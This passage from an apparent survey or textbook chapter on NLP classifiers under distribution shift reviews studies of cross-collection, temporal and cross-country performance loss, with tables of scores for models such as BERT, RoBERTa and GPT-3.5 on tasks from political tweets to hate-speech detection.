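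That gap of nine points understates the remaining problem. When Volf and Simko trained the same model on all ten collections, its average score was 87.2, so leaving a collection out lowered the score on that collection by 21 points on average. The gap was smaller because the leave-one-out models also did worse on the collections they were trained on, perhaps because Volf and Simko saved each model at the point in training where it did best on part of the left-out collection. That choice also makes the 66.2 optimistic, since someone with a new collection would have no labels for deciding when to save the model.

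A change of genre cannot explain all of the loss. POLITICS lost more than 25 points when either of two large news collections was left out of its training data, even though other news remained. Most of the news articles were labelled using a rating of the whole outlet, so a model could do well by recognising outlets. BERT scored 99.5 on podcast descriptions when trained on them, but a model trained only on podcasts averaged 43.4 elsewhere, probably because it had learned to recognise the shows. Volf and Simko acknowledge that they did not test for such shortcuts.

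### A benchmark of harder shifts

Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Revisiting Out-of-distribution Robustness in NLP*, argued that the shifts in earlier studies were too easy. Their benchmark, BOSS, covers five tasks with 20 data sets. A sentiment classifier trained on Amazon reviews lost almost nothing on IMDb film reviews, so they left IMDb out. T5, a pretrained model that writes its answers as text, scored 90.9% on Amazon reviews after fine-tuning, 75.2% on critics' film reviews and 49.9% on tweets. When it was trained to detect toxic comments, its score fell from 87.2% to between 57% and 69% on three other data sets.

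Yuan and colleagues also tried five training methods meant to make models more robust, but none consistently beat ordinary fine-tuning. GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model, did better on the new data with only instructions and no fine-tuning. It scored 85.6% on the Amazon reviews, 77.0% on the critics' reviews and 68.3% on the tweets. Yuan and colleagues caution that its pretraining text may have included some of the test sets.

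Later results complicate the advice to prefer a large prompted model for new data. *How to Handle Different Types of Out-of-Distribution Scenarios in Computational Argumentation?* (Waldis, Hou and Gurevych, 2023) compared prompting with fine-tuning on seven English-language tasks. The best prompted model, Orca-2, averaged 66.2, while a much smaller DeBERTa model, fine-tuned to fill in a blank with the label, averaged 71.2. The prompted models did better when the new data came from a different collection with a different mix of labels, and the fine-tuned model did better when only the topic changed.

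### Why do the losses differ so much?

Waldis and colleagues' results for an ordinary fine-tuned BERT cover almost the whole range of losses. The scores are macro-F1.

| Task | What changes | Without the shift | With the shift | Loss |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Is a review positive? | Product category | 90.4 | 89.3 | 1.1 |
| Is a sentence relevant evidence? | Topic | 78.9 | 74.7 | 4.2 |
| Are two arguments similar? | Topic | 76.4 | 68.4 | 8.0 |
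| Is an argument for, against or neutral? | Topic | 67.3 | 57.5 | 9.8 |
| Which of two arguments is better? | Topic | 87.9 | 75.5 | 12.4 |
| Is a text for, against or neutral? | Collection (social media, news, debates) | 61.1 | 31.1 | 30.0 |
| Does one sentence follow from another? | Collection | 93.6 | 50.7 | 42.9 |

Models lose little accuracy on reviews of a new type of product, because words such as "excellent" and "disappointing" mean much the same for most products. They lose more on arguments about a new topic. A model trained on arguments about nuclear energy may learn that "accident" signals opposition, which is of little use in a debate about school uniforms.

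Volf and Simko found a similar contrast. They also trained models to decide whether a text was about politics, using 28 collections, and BERT's average F1 fell only from 97.6 to 93.3 on the collection left out. For political leaning, F1 fell by 26.5 points. Words such as "senator" and "election" indicate politics in both tweets and articles, but they don't show which side the writer is on. Detecting political texts was also easier because many of the collections, such as recipes, contained none.

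The two largest losses in the table came with the two largest changes in the mix of labels. But the mix can't explain everything. The evidence task had the third-largest change and a loss of only 4 points, while Roussinov and Sharoff's classifiers lost 16 to 30 points with no change in the mix. Part of the 43-point loss is probably due to HANS, one of the three inference collections, which was built to expose reliance on superficial cues.

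A poorly placed cutoff can make a loss look worse than it is, as with Verma's fake-news classifiers. *Detecting the Machine* (2026) tested how well fine-tuned models tell human writing from AI writing. When RoBERTa was trained on the HC3 collection, its accuracy fell from 96.8% on HC3 to 79.7% on another collection, ELI5. When it was trained on ELI5 and tested on HC3, accuracy fell only from 96.5% to 90.5%. Yet its ROC-AUC, which doesn't depend on a cutoff, fell slightly less in the first case (from 0.999 to 0.974) than in the second (from 1.000 to 0.966). The model trained on HC3 still ranked most AI texts in ELI5 above most human ones, but its average AI score for human texts rose from 0.06 to 0.41. A few labelled examples from ELI5 would have been enough to choose a better cutoff.

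Training on more varied data usually helps, because a model gains less from relying on clues that work in only one collection. It is hard to say how much of the benefit comes from variety alone, since Volf and Simko's nine collections also supplied several times as much text as one. BERT gained 13 points and RoBERTa 18 when Roussinov and Sharoff increased the off-topic training data from 100 to 1,000 texts per genre, without adding the missing topic. Pretraining on unlabelled text may help too. POLITICS, which was pretrained on political news, beat RoBERTa by almost nine points on the collections left out of fine-tuning, although its pretraining data may have included some of the test articles.

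## How quickly does a classifier go out of date?

Classifiers go out of date at very different rates. Over about five years, one fine-tuned classifier lost 43 points and another lost less than one. Much of the difference seems to come from how the label relates to the text. A sentence about hospitals is about welfare in any year, but which party attacks the president depends on who is president. Later texts can also be easier or harder to classify than earlier ones, so the change in a model's score does not measure how far out of date it is. On some tasks, an old model's score rose over the years, but a newer model still scored higher.

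### Politicians' tweets and restaurant reviews

The English manifesto classifiers lost only one or two points on manifestos from the next few years. Luu, Khashabi and colleagues (2021) report a much wider range of losses in *Time Waits for No One! Analysis and Challenges of Temporal Misalignment*. They fine-tuned GPT-2, an early OpenAI model that generates text, on eight tasks with dated texts. Over five years, they write, F1 can fall by as much as 40 points for predicting a politician's party from a tweet, or as little as 1 point for predicting the star rating of a Yelp review.

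They trained each model on text from a single period. The table gives macro-F1 for the first and last periods of seven tasks. It omits the eighth, news summarisation, which has no categories and therefore no macro-F1.

| Task | Periods | Old model, old texts | Old model, new texts | New model, new texts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Party of a US politician's tweet | 2015, 2020 | 91.4 | 48.4 | 78.0 |
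| Publisher of a news article | 2009–10, 2015–16 | 94.1 | 52.4 | 88.2 |
| Type of scientific term | 1980–99, 2010–16 | 67.9 | 57.2 | 72.5 |
| Conference that published a paper | 2009–11, 2018–20 | 79.0 | 72.0 | 85.0 |
| Person, place or organisation in a tweet | 2014, 2019 | 74.3 | 68.9 | 74.6 |
| Framing of a news story | 2009–10, 2015–16 | 27.0 | 26.0 | 33.4 |
| Stars in a Yelp review | 2014, 2019 | 58.6 | 58.3 | 58.3 |

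Luu and colleagues calculate that classifiers lose an average of 7.72 points per year of distance between training and test data when predicting the party of a tweet, and 0.26 points on Yelp. Over five years, these rates come to about 39 points and 1 point, close to the 40 points and 1 point given earlier. For each test period, they measure how far every other model falls short of the one trained on data from that period. They count the shortfall as negative for models trained on earlier data and positive for models trained on later data, then fit a straight line through the results. The slope is the average loss per year.

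A macro-F1 of 48.4 on the political tweets is no better than tossing a coin, which would score about 49 if one party wrote two-thirds of the tweets. The change in the mix of labels explains very little of the fall, even though Republican tweets outnumbered Democratic ones by more than two to one in 2015 and the reverse was true by 2020. A model that recognised 94% of Republican tweets and 89% of Democratic ones would get the 2015 score of 91.4, and would still score about 90 if the mix were reversed.

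A more likely explanation is concept shift. In 2015, a tweet attacking the president probably came from a Republican, and in 2020 it probably came from a Democrat. Luu and colleagues did not test this explanation, but concept shift would also explain why the model trained on 2020 tweets scored only 45.8 on tweets from 2015.

The publisher task had equal numbers of articles from Fox News, the *New York Times* and the *Washington Post* in every period, so a change in the mix of labels can't explain its loss in performance. A publisher's choice of subjects and its house style are useful clues only until they change, but they don't always change quickly. Verma's fake-news classifiers, which probably relied on house style, still worked on later articles.

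Changes in a platform's language don't explain the spread either. Two of the tasks used tweets, but performance at sorting names into people, places and organisations fell by only about 1 point per year. "Finola" is a person's name in any year. The eight manifesto topics are probably similarly stable, and the manifesto classifiers were also trained on more than three decades of text instead of one period.

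Classifiers that predict how people react to a text may go out of date fastest. *From Competition to Collaboration* (2026) describes a classifier that predicts engagement with questions on Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer forums. Without retraining, its ROC-AUC fell from about 0.76 to below 0.45 in 52 weeks, by which point it ranked questions worse than chance. Retraining every 13 weeks kept the ROC-AUC mostly between 0.65 and 0.70.

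### A grid of training and test years

Temporal deterioration is how much a fixed model's score falls as the test data get later. Temporal adaptation is how much the score on a given period rises when the training data are more recent. Measuring both requires several models and several test periods.

Agarwal and Nenkova (2022), in *Temporal Effects on Pre-trained Models for Language Processing Tasks*, did this for four tasks in English:

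- finding the names of people, places and organisations in tweets from 2014 to 2019
- restoring capital letters in sentences from the *New York Times*, 1987 to 2004
- recognising negative Amazon reviews, 2001 to 2018
- assigning *New York Times* articles to one of eight sections, such as sports or business, from their first 50 words, 1987 to 2004.

They chose tasks where the right answer does not depend on the date. They divided each collection into six slices of equal size, each covering one year for the tweets and three years for the rest. They trained a model on each of the first five slices and tested it on every later one. The examples used for tuning also came from the training slice, since someone deploying a classifier has no labelled text from the future. Every score is an average over three random seeds.

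The grid below shows F1 for RoBERTa on the names in tweets.

| Test year | Trained on 2014 | 2015 | 2016 | 2017 | 2018 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2015 | 67.5 | | | | |
| 2016 | 69.4 | 72.0 | | | |
| 2017 | 68.3 | 70.5 | 70.3 | | |
| 2018 | 67.8 | 68.3 | 69.3 | 68.6 | |
| 2019 | 77.8 | 78.3 | 78.9 | 78.3 | 80.0 |

Each column follows one model as it ages, which shows deterioration. Each row compares models of different ages on the same tweets, which shows adaptation. To summarise the grid, let M(i, j) be the score on slice j of the model trained on slice i. Then

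deterioration score = average of M(i, j) − M(i, i + 1), for all j > i + 1,

adaptation score = average of M(i, j) − M(1, j), for all i > 1 and j > i.

The first formula compares each model's later scores with its score on the slice just after its training data. A negative result means that the models did worse on later data. The second compares each newer model with the oldest one on the same test slice, so a positive result means that newer training data helped. With six slices, each formula averages ten differences. Agarwal and Nenkova also calculate versions that compare only neighbouring slices.

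For this grid, the deterioration score is +3.2 and the adaptation score is +1.4. The positive deterioration score makes the models seem to have improved with age, but only because every model scored about ten points higher on tweets from 2019 than on those from 2018. Without 2019, the deterioration score would be −0.5, while the adaptation score would barely change, at +1.6. Adaptation is the steadier measure because both models in each comparison are tested on the same tweets.

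### Results with and without pretraining

The next table compares RoBERTa with two versions of an LSTM. One LSTM started from GloVe, a set of word vectors learned from web pages, and the other started from random vectors. "Old" is the model trained on the first slice, and "new" is the one trained on the fifth.

| Task | Model | Old, on slice 2 | Old, on slice 6 | New, on slice 6 | Deterioration score | Adaptation score |
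| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Names | RoBERTa | 67.5 | 77.8 | 80.0 | +3.2 | 1.4 |
| | GloVe | 55.2 | 54.1 | 63.0 | −1.3 | 4.1 |
| | Random | 21.8 | 10.1 | 23.9 | −6.6 | 6.4 |
| Capital letters | RoBERTa | 97.5 | 94.4 | 95.6 | −1.1 | 0.4 |
| | GloVe | 93.8 | 93.0 | 94.6 | −0.6 | 0.3 |
| | Random | 89.0 | 86.0 | 88.2 | −1.5 | 0.7 |
| Negative reviews | RoBERTa | 69.9 | 73.9 | 78.9 | +2.5 | 2.5 |
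| | GloVe | 44.9 | 42.8 | 64.7 | +0.8 | 10.3 |
| | Random | 41.6 | 37.7 | 59.7 | −0.2 | 9.0 |
| Newspaper sections | RoBERTa | 84.2 | 78.2 | 86.6 | −3.7 | 5.8 |
| | GloVe | 73.0 | 68.4 | 78.1 | −2.7 | 7.9 |
| | Random | 59.7 | 48.0 | 68.6 | −5.7 | 16.7 |

RoBERTa clearly deteriorated on the newspaper-section task as the test articles got newer. The model trained on articles from 1987 to 1989 scored 84.2 on articles from the next three years and 78.2 on articles from 2002 to 2004. A model trained on articles from 1999 to 2001 scored 86.6 on the 2002 to 2004 articles. Newer training data helped RoBERTa on all four tasks, though only slightly on the one involving capital letters.

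The models without pretraining deteriorated most on every task. On newspaper sections, the oldest one lost almost 12 points, twice as much as RoBERTa, and on names it lost more than half its score. RoBERTa probably deteriorated less because of its pretraining rather than its different design, since GloVe's pretrained vectors also greatly reduced the deterioration in a network much like the one that used random vectors.

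Better pretraining did not always reduce deterioration further. Agarwal and Nenkova say RoBERTa deteriorated least, but on newspaper sections and capital letters its average deterioration was larger than GloVe's. RoBERTa still scored far higher. On the last slice of newspaper sections, RoBERTa with the oldest labels scored 78.2 and GloVe with the newest scored 78.1, so switching to RoBERTa helped as much as using labels that were twelve years newer. When the models are closer in quality, it is less clear whether a better model or newer labels will help more. On the same articles, BERT with new labels scored 86.2, eight points more than RoBERTa with old ones, but on names RoBERTa with old labels did slightly better than BERT with new ones.

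These results are all for English. *Examining and Adapting Time for Multilingual Classification via Mixture of Temporal Experts* (Liu, Han and Huang, 2025) reports a similar grid for Trustpilot reviews in English, French, German and Danish, with each language divided into four periods. In English, French and Danish, classifiers trained on the first period and tested on the last did more than 3% worse than classifiers trained on the last. The two periods were three years apart for English and French and about six for Danish. In all four languages, losses were usually smaller when classifiers were trained and tested on neighbouring periods.

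### How an old model can hold up and still be out of date

On negative reviews, the oldest RoBERTa model, trained just before the second slice, scored 69.9 on that slice and 4 points higher on the last one. The newest model, trained just before the last slice, scored 78.9 on it, 5 points more than the oldest model. The later reviews were easier to classify, so a newly trained model scored 9 points higher on the last slice than on the second. The oldest model gained only 4 of those points because of its age.

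Newspaper sections show the same effect on a smaller scale. The old model's score fell by 6.0 points, but the newest model scored 8.4 points higher than the old one on the same articles. The 6.0-point fall understates the loss because the last slice was a little easier than the second. In Luu and colleagues' tests, the old model for the framing of news stories lost only 1 point in about six years, but a new one beat it by more than 7 points.

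In the manifesto study, Aßenmacher and colleagues measured only how much the old models' performance dropped. They did not train a model on manifestos from 2019 to 2022, so newer training data might have helped even though their performance had dropped so little.

Agarwal and Nenkova trained each model on a single slice so that newer models would not benefit from having more data. In practice, someone who labels new texts can add them to the old ones, but with a fixed labelling budget they must decide whether to label only recent texts. Thomas, Block and Goldblum (2026), in *LLM Evaluation is a Forecasting Problem*, tested this by fine-tuning Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a much larger model than BERT, to identify the kind of programming weakness behind a reported security flaw. For the same number of labels, training on the latest year gave higher accuracy in the following year than training on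 a sample of all earlier years, by 2.6 points on average. This held for every year and budget they tried.

### When pretraining text is newer than the labels

Most of these tests are flawed because the underlying model was pretrained on text about the later years it is tested on. RoBERTa's pretraining text, for example, included Wikipedia up to about 2018 and news up to February 2019, so even a RoBERTa classifier trained on labels from 1987 had already processed text about the events of 2004. A classifier in use today has not been pretrained on text about the coming years, so tests on old collections may understate how much it will deteriorate.

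Agarwal and Nenkova checked whether overlap between the pretraining text and the test period affected their results, and concluded that it probably matters little. GloVe dates from 2014, so it had no text from the period of the last Amazon slice, 2016 to 2018. GloVe models' scores still rose on that slice, by slightly more than on the earlier ones. RoBERTa had pretraining text from the whole period but still deteriorated on newspaper sections.

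Neither check is very strong. The last Amazon slice was easier for most models, which could have hidden a loss from missing knowledge. RoBERTa might have deteriorated more on newspaper sections if it had not been pretrained on the later text. Settling the question would require pretraining the same model several times on text with different end dates, which Agarwal and Nenkova recommend but did not have the computing power to do.

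The English manifestos are a cleaner test because BERT, which appeared in 2018, and DistilBERT, which used the same pretraining text, had no text about Covid-19 in their pretraining. Both still lost little performance on the later manifestos. At least for broad topics, a classifier can apparently work well even when its pretraining text lacks several years of news.

### Updating the encoder with recent text

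If missing knowledge were the main problem, further pretraining on recent unlabelled text should help. Röttger and Pierrehumbert (2021) tested this on Reddit comments in *Temporal Adaptation of BERT and Performance on Downstream Document Classification*. Their classifier predicted which of five political forums a comment came from. The comments dated from March 2017 to February 2020, with equal numbers from each forum in every month.

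Before fine-tuning, they continued BERT's pretraining on a million unlabelled comments from two news forums, drawn either from all months or only from the month of the test. They chose the labelled data in the same two ways, using 20,000 comments each time. The table gives macro-F1, where guessing would score 20.

| Further pretraining | Labels from all months | Labels from the test month |
| --- | --- | --- |
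| None | 43.2 | 45.4 |
| News comments from all months | 43.8 | 46.0 |
| News comments from the test month | 43.8 | 46.1 |

Labels from the right month added about 2 points. Further pretraining on unlabelled comments added about half a point, and the month they came from made almost no difference. The pattern was similar with only 2,000 labels, except that further pretraining added about 3 points, whichever month the comments came from.

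Training on the recent comments did make BERT better at filling in blanked-out words from the same month, especially names in the news, such as "Kavanaugh" in October 2018, when the US Senate confirmed Brett Kavanaugh to the Supreme Court. But people in all five forums were discussing him, so knowing the name did not help to tell the forums apart. The forums differed in how they talked about him, and BERT could not learn this from comments in general news forums. Röttger and Pierrehumbert expect recent text to help more when an event matters to only one category, or over decades instead of months.

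Luu and colleagues mostly found the same. Further pretraining on tweets from 2020 raised the old party classifier's score on that year's tweets from 48.4 to 50.8, while training on new labels raised it to 78.0. The exception was their conference task, where further pretraining on recent papers raised the old model's score from 72.0 to 86.0, about the same as the score of a model trained on new labels. Scores on that task were erratic, though. When the model had already been trained on new labels, the same pretraining lowered its score from 85.0 to 79.4.

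### Does it matter which way the gap runs?

A model can be too new for its texts as well as too old, which matters to a historian who wants to apply a current classifier to an archive. For language models in general, Thomas and colleagues found that performance falls more on text newer than the training data than on older text. They trained a separate model on web text from each year in three large collections, which together run from 2013 to 2025, and tested every model on every year.

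Their measure was loss, which is low when a model gives high probability to the words that actually come next. If L(s, t) is the loss on text from year t of a model trained on year s, the excess loss is

ΔL(s, t) = L(s, t) − L(t, t).

Like the target drop, this measure adjusts for some years' text being harder than others'. Excess loss grew smoothly with the distance between the two years, and it grew faster when the test year came after the training year. Some of this reflects how the text was gathered rather than changes in language. For example, Common Crawl, the source of all three collections, began to cover many more websites in 2017.

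Classifiers don't consistently do worse on later text than on earlier text. Röttger and Pierrehumbert report that theirs did, and that the difference was statistically significant across all 36 months. But they print scores for only nine of those months, and in these the models did slightly worse on earlier text. Compared with a model trained on all months, they scored on average 3.4% lower on earlier months and 2.7% lower on later ones. Luu and colleagues also found mixed results. Compared with a model trained on text from the same period as the test data, their publisher classifier scored 36 points lower on later text and 23 lower on earlier text, while their party classifier scored 30 points lower on later text and 46 lower on earlier text.

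### Steady models are not always accurate

Someone choosing a classifier to use for several years might look for the one that deteriorates least. Holzinger and Colletti compared how much 19 text models deteriorated on Amazon reviews from 2014 to 2023, divided into half-years. Their "temporal drift matrix" resembles Agarwal and Nenkova's grid, except that each model learns from all the data up to a cutoff date, and the matrix also includes tests on the training periods.

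They froze their encoders, so the results may not hold for fine-tuned models. They trained the usual added layer on BERT and similar models, and also trained several small networks on RoBERTa's frozen vectors. The models predicted a rating from one to five stars, and the error is the average squared difference from the true rating, with each star level counted equally.

| Model | Error, current period | Error, later periods | Increase |
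| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DeBERTa, frozen | 0.806 | 0.849 | 0.043 |
| BERT, frozen | 0.924 | 0.999 | 0.075 |
| RoBERTa, frozen | 0.856 | 0.944 | 0.088 |
| Small transformer on RoBERTa's vectors | 0.686 | 0.776 | 0.090 |
| LSTM on RoBERTa's vectors | 0.696 | 0.824 | 0.128 |

DeBERTa was the steadiest model, but the small transformer and the LSTM both made smaller errors on later reviews, even though the small transformer's error grew twice as fast as DeBERTa's and the LSTM's increased the most of all 19 models. Holzinger and Colletti argue that the models that fit the training reviews most closely end up among the least accurate on reviews written long enough afterward. This is partly true of models trained only on the first half of 2014, where the LSTM did slightly worse than DeBERTa on later reviews. With later training cutoffs, the close-fitting models were usually among the best.

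A model's stability over time on one task did not carry over to other tasks either. In classifying scientific papers by subject area, most models lost about 3 points of ROC-AUC on papers from later years, but DeBERTa lost 6.5, more than any model except ELECTRA.

A similar trade-off appears in fully fine-tuned models. Guo, Hu and Yang (2023), in *Predict the Future from the Past?*, used 418,893 posts from StockTwits, a social network for investors, whose writers had marked them as optimistic or pessimistic about a stock. For each month from 2014 to 2016, they trained a classifier and tested it on other posts from that month and on posts from the next month. The table gives BERT's average F1 over the two categories for three ways of using past data.

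| Training data | Same month | Next month | Drop |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All months so far | 67.4 | 66.2 | 1.2 |
| Latest month only | 72.5 | 67.8 | 4.7 |
| Latest month, starting from the previous month's classifier | 79.1 | 75.8 | 3.3 |

Training on all months at once gave the smallest drop but also the lowest score on the next month. The reason for the low score is unclear, since the classifier that Guo and colleagues updated every month had learned from the same posts, one month at a time. The LSTM, which had no pretraining, scored much higher on the next month when trained on all months than when trained on only the latest one (71.0 compared with 62.2).

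Losing up to 5 points in a single month is very fast compared with the manifestos. The company names in the posts are probably one cause. Investors' optimism about Tesla tended to follow its share price, so a classifier trained in a good month could learn to treat the word "Tesla" as a sign of optimism. That shortcut would fail as soon as the price fell. Performance dropped most on pessimistic posts, which were the minority. When BERT was trained only on the latest month, its F1 fell by 8.3 points on pessimistic posts and by 1.1 on optimistic ones.

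## Why do countries that share a language differ?

DistilBERT lost about eight points of accuracy on manifestos from an English-speaking country missing from its training data, which was also in English. The new country has its own names and institutions, its politicians argue about different subjects, and its readers may judge the same sentence differently. Studies of news, hate speech and parliamentary debates show that all three differences can matter. But some countries' texts are harder to classify regardless of the training data, and the usual test of transfer between countries cannot separate that difficulty from a loss caused by the change of country.

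### Unfamiliar names and institutions

A classifier trained on British manifestos can learn that "NHS" signals welfare. Irish manifestos will instead mention the HSE, Ireland's health service, and the classifier may mislabel a sentence that gives no other clue to its topic. This is covariate shift, because the wording differs but the sentence would belong under welfare in either country.

The clearest measurements come from a related task, finding the names in news articles and sorting them into people, places, organisations and other names. For *Do "English" Named Entity Recognizers Work Well on Global Englishes?*, Shan, Bauer and colleagues (2024) collected 1,075 English-language articles from around the world, leaving out mainstream British and American news. They compared models trained on these articles with models trained on CoNLL, a standard collection of British newswire. The table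 gives F1 for a model built on RoBERTa.

| Training data | British news | Worldwide news | Africa only | Indigenous news only |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| British | 92.5 | 83.3 | 83.1 | 76.1 |
| Worldwide | 75.7 | 90.2 | 89.6 | 86.8 |
| Both | 92.0 | 90.1 | 89.3 | 87.3 |

The model trained on British news scored 9 points lower on worldwide news than on British news. About 2 of those points reflect harder text, since even a model trained on worldwide news scored that much lower on it than the British model did on British news. The other 7 are the target drop, the gap between the two models on worldwide news. Training on both collections recovered nearly all of those 7 points and lowered the score on British news by only half a point, which suggests that few of the labels conflict.

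In one error, the model labelled Garma, an Indigenous festival in northern Australia, as a place in a sentence about the prime minister's attendance "at Garma". It labelled the sentence correctly when Shan and colleagues replaced the name with "Thanksgiving". Swapping in a familiar equivalent is a simple check for covariate shift. If the swap corrects the error, the unfamiliar name probably caused it.

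Some of the 7-point loss may be due to time rather than geography, because CoNLL dates from 2003 and some of the worldwide articles mention leaders who took office in 2022. The loss should be smaller for topic classification, where a sentence usually contains other clues.

Familiar words can mislead a classifier too. The 2022 survey *Handling Bias in Toxic Speech Detection* reports that "muslim" and "hindu" raised toxicity scores even in harmless contexts. It describes a method that finds such words by inserting them into 33 template sentences, such as "I dislike ___", and recording how the score changes.

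### Different agendas

Countries also differ in what people write about. For *HateDay* (Tonneau, Liu and colleagues, 2024), annotators labelled 20,000 random tweets from each of four countries where English is the main language on Twitter. All the tweets came from one day in September 2022. Hate speech made up 1.7% of the tweets from India and 0.2% of those from Kenya. Religion was the target of 41% of the Indian hate speech and none of the Kenyan.

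Such differences can change a classifier's results even if it recognises each category equally well everywhere. Suppose it finds 60% of hateful tweets and wrongly flags 1% of the others. If p is the share of tweets that are hateful, its precision is

0.6p / (0.6p + 0.01(1 − p)).

That gives 51% in India and 11% in Kenya.

The same effect complicates comparisons between countries. The table shows the scores of Perspective, Google's widely used toxicity detector.

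| Country | Share of tweets that are hateful | Average precision |
| --- | --- | --- |
| India | 1.7% | 42.9% |
| United States | 0.5% | 12.3% |
| Nigeria | 0.3% | 8.6% |
| Kenya | 0.2% | 9.1% |

Perspective has a far higher average precision on Indian tweets than on American ones, but much of the difference could come from hate speech being more common in the Indian tweets. A random ranking's average precision is about equal to the share of hateful tweets, and Perspective's is about 25 times that share in both countries. The Kenyan score is especially uncertain because the sample had only 31 hateful tweets.

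Tonneau and colleagues offer another explanation, which is how well the targets covered by academic data sets match the targets of real hate speech. Across the eight languages and four countries in *HateDay*, detection worked better where the match was closer (a correlation of 0.76). The amount of labelled data had no significant relation to performance. India had both a good match and a lot of hate speech, so both explanations may be partly right.

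If two countries differ only in their mix of topics, a topic classifier's recall within each topic stays the same, and reweighting can correct for part of the drop in performance. A fall in recall within topics means that something other than the mix differs.

### Readers who judge the same text differently

In *Exploring Cross-Cultural Differences in English Hate Speech Annotations*, Lee, Jung and colleagues (2023) tested whether readers from different countries disagree about the same texts. They took 980 posts from an existing, mostly American data set and collected 150 each from Australia, Britain, Singapore and South Africa. Five people from each of those countries and five from the United States labelled all 1,580 posts as hateful or not, and the majority decided each country's label.

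All five countries agreed on only 56.2% of the posts. Agreement between pairs of countries averaged 78.8%, ranging from 74.0% for Singapore and South Africa to 83.7% for Australia and Britain.

Much of this disagreement has little to do with nationality. Lee and colleagues also compared pairs of random groups, drawing five labels for each group regardless of country. The two groups agreed 81% of the time. On average, two countries disagreed only about 2 percentage points more often than two random groups, though Singapore and South Africa disagreed 7 points more often. Singapore's labels differed most from the others, perhaps partly because its annotators came from a different recruitment platform.

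The researchers examined 400 of the disputed posts and found that sarcasm was the most common reason for disagreement, followed by personal bias on divisive subjects. Annotators can also disagree because some lack background knowledge. Annotators from every country except South Africa labelled a racist joke about Harlem as hateful, perhaps because some South African annotators did not know that Harlem is a historically Black neighbourhood.

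Whatever the reason, the disagreement limits the accuracy of any classifier that reads only the text. The labels from Singapore and South Africa differ on 26% of the posts, and a classifier must be wrong on each of these by one country's standard. Its error rates for the two countries must therefore add up to at least 26%. This sum is the term λ in the limit proved by Ben-David and colleagues.

Naming the country in the input could in principle remove the conflict, but it did not help GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023 that Lee and colleagues tested without fine-tuning. GPT-4 matched 80.6% of the American labels and 74.7% of the Singaporean ones. When the prompt asked whether a post was hateful in Singapore, agreement with the Singaporean labels fell slightly, to 73.3%. Noisy labels don't fully explain the gap between the countries, because GPT-4 still matched 95% of the American labels and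 only 87% of the Singaporean ones on posts where all five of a country's annotators agreed.

Concept shift of this kind would cause errors, often in a consistent direction, even on texts whose words are all familiar to the model. More source data would not remove them. Such errors are hard to identify in the manifestos because an apparent difference between two countries may only reflect how their coders labelled the texts.

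### An American classifier on Nigerian tweets

All three causes can operate at once, as they probably did in *NaijaHate* (Tonneau, Quinta de Castro and colleagues, 2024). The study fine-tuned XLM-T, a version of XLM-R with further pretraining on tweets, on four collections of labelled posts. It then tested each classifier on a random sample of about 30,000 Nigerian tweets and on 1,965 Nigerian tweets that various models had rated as likely to be hateful. About half of the 1,965 were hateful. The table gives average precision in per cent.

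| Fine-tuning data | Likely hateful tweets | Random tweets |
| --- | --- | --- |
| American posts (HateXplain) | 51.8 | 0.6 |
| Nigerian tweets about protests and an election | 63.7 | 1.9 |
| Nigerian tweets about Fulani herdsmen | 68.9 | 3.3 |
| Nigerian tweets about many groups (NaijaHate) | 84.5 | 22.5 |
| Random ranking, for comparison | about 50 | about 0.2 |

The American classifier was hardly better than chance on the likely hateful tweets, partly because of differences in vocabulary. For example, it gave high hate scores to a Hausa greeting meaning "how are you" because one of the words is spelled like an American antisemitic slur.

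However, two of the Nigerian collections also gave very low scores on random tweets, so nationality cannot explain most of the gap between 0.6 and 22.5. The kinds of hate speech a data set covers also matter. A classifier trained only on hatred of Fulani herdsmen did badly on other kinds, such as misogyny. *A Dataset for Misogyny Detection in Polish Social Media* (2026) describes a similar problem within one language, where models trained on hateful language in general transferred only partly to misogyny. When two countries' data sets use different definitions of hate speech, training a model on one and testing it on the other also measures the difference in definitions.

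The NaijaHate classifier had a further advantage, because the same four annotators labelled its training data and the test tweets. The random sample contained only 49 hateful tweets, but the gap is far too large to be due to chance. The comparison also doesn't isolate the effect of country, because about 77% of Nigerian tweets are in English and the rest include Nigerian Pidgin, Hausa and Yoruba.

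Pretraining on local text helped. With the same labels, a version of XLM-R pretrained on 198 million Nigerian tweets scored 33.1 on the random sample, compared with 22.5 for XLM-T, which was pretrained on a similar number of tweets from around the world. But BERTweet, pretrained on English tweets in general, did about as well as the Nigerian model.

### From the German parliament to the Austrian one

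Pätz, Beyer and colleagues (2025), in *Analyzing German Parliamentary Speeches*, tested transfer between two countries with more similar politics, Germany and Austria. They trained one classifier to sort Bundestag speeches into six topics and another to label them positive or negative. They had 557 labelled speeches for topic and 445 for sentiment, and kept a fifth of each for testing. They then labelled 80 speeches from the Austrian National Council.

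| Measure | German speeches | Austrian speeches |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Topic, ROC-AUC | 0.94 | 0.84 |
| Sentiment, ROC-AUC | 0.89 | 0.78 |
| Sentiment, accuracy | 0.85 | 0.49 |

The topic classifier used Word2Vec vectors learned from the Bundestag speeches, and the sentiment classifier used TF-IDF values. Neither was a fine-tuned transformer, and a model pretrained on a wider range of German text might have lost less performance.

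The sentiment classifier labelled about 41 positive speeches as negative and no negative speeches as positive. Labelling every Austrian speech "positive" would have been at least as accurate. The classifier still tended to rank positive speeches above negative ones (ROC-AUC 0.78), so a new cutoff, chosen with a few labelled Austrian speeches, would probably have recovered much of the accuracy.

Pätz and colleagues suggest that Austrian politicians may use a different tone. A change in the mix of praise and criticism is a less likely explanation, because the classifier recognised at most half of the positive speeches. With so few speeches, the fall of 0.11 in ROC-AUC has a margin of error of roughly 0.12, so it could be due to chance, but the fall in accuracy is much too large to be explained that way.

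### Is the country different, or just difficult?

A leave-one-country-out test estimates how well a classifier will work in a country that has no labelled text. It is less useful for explaining why accuracy falls or for ranking countries by how different they are.

One problem is that the amount of training data depends on which country is left out. Of the 130,888 German-language sentences that Aßenmacher and colleagues used, about 67,000 remain for training without Germany and about 130,000 without Italy. In English, about 111,000 remain without Canada, more than the 91,618 used to train the in-distribution model. The test can therefore understate or exaggerate a loss.

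The mix of training documents also changes depending on which country is left out. Without Germany, half of the remaining German-language sentences are from Austria, and without Italy, nearly half are from Germany. Each country's score therefore comes from a different model, trained on a different set of parties, years and coders.

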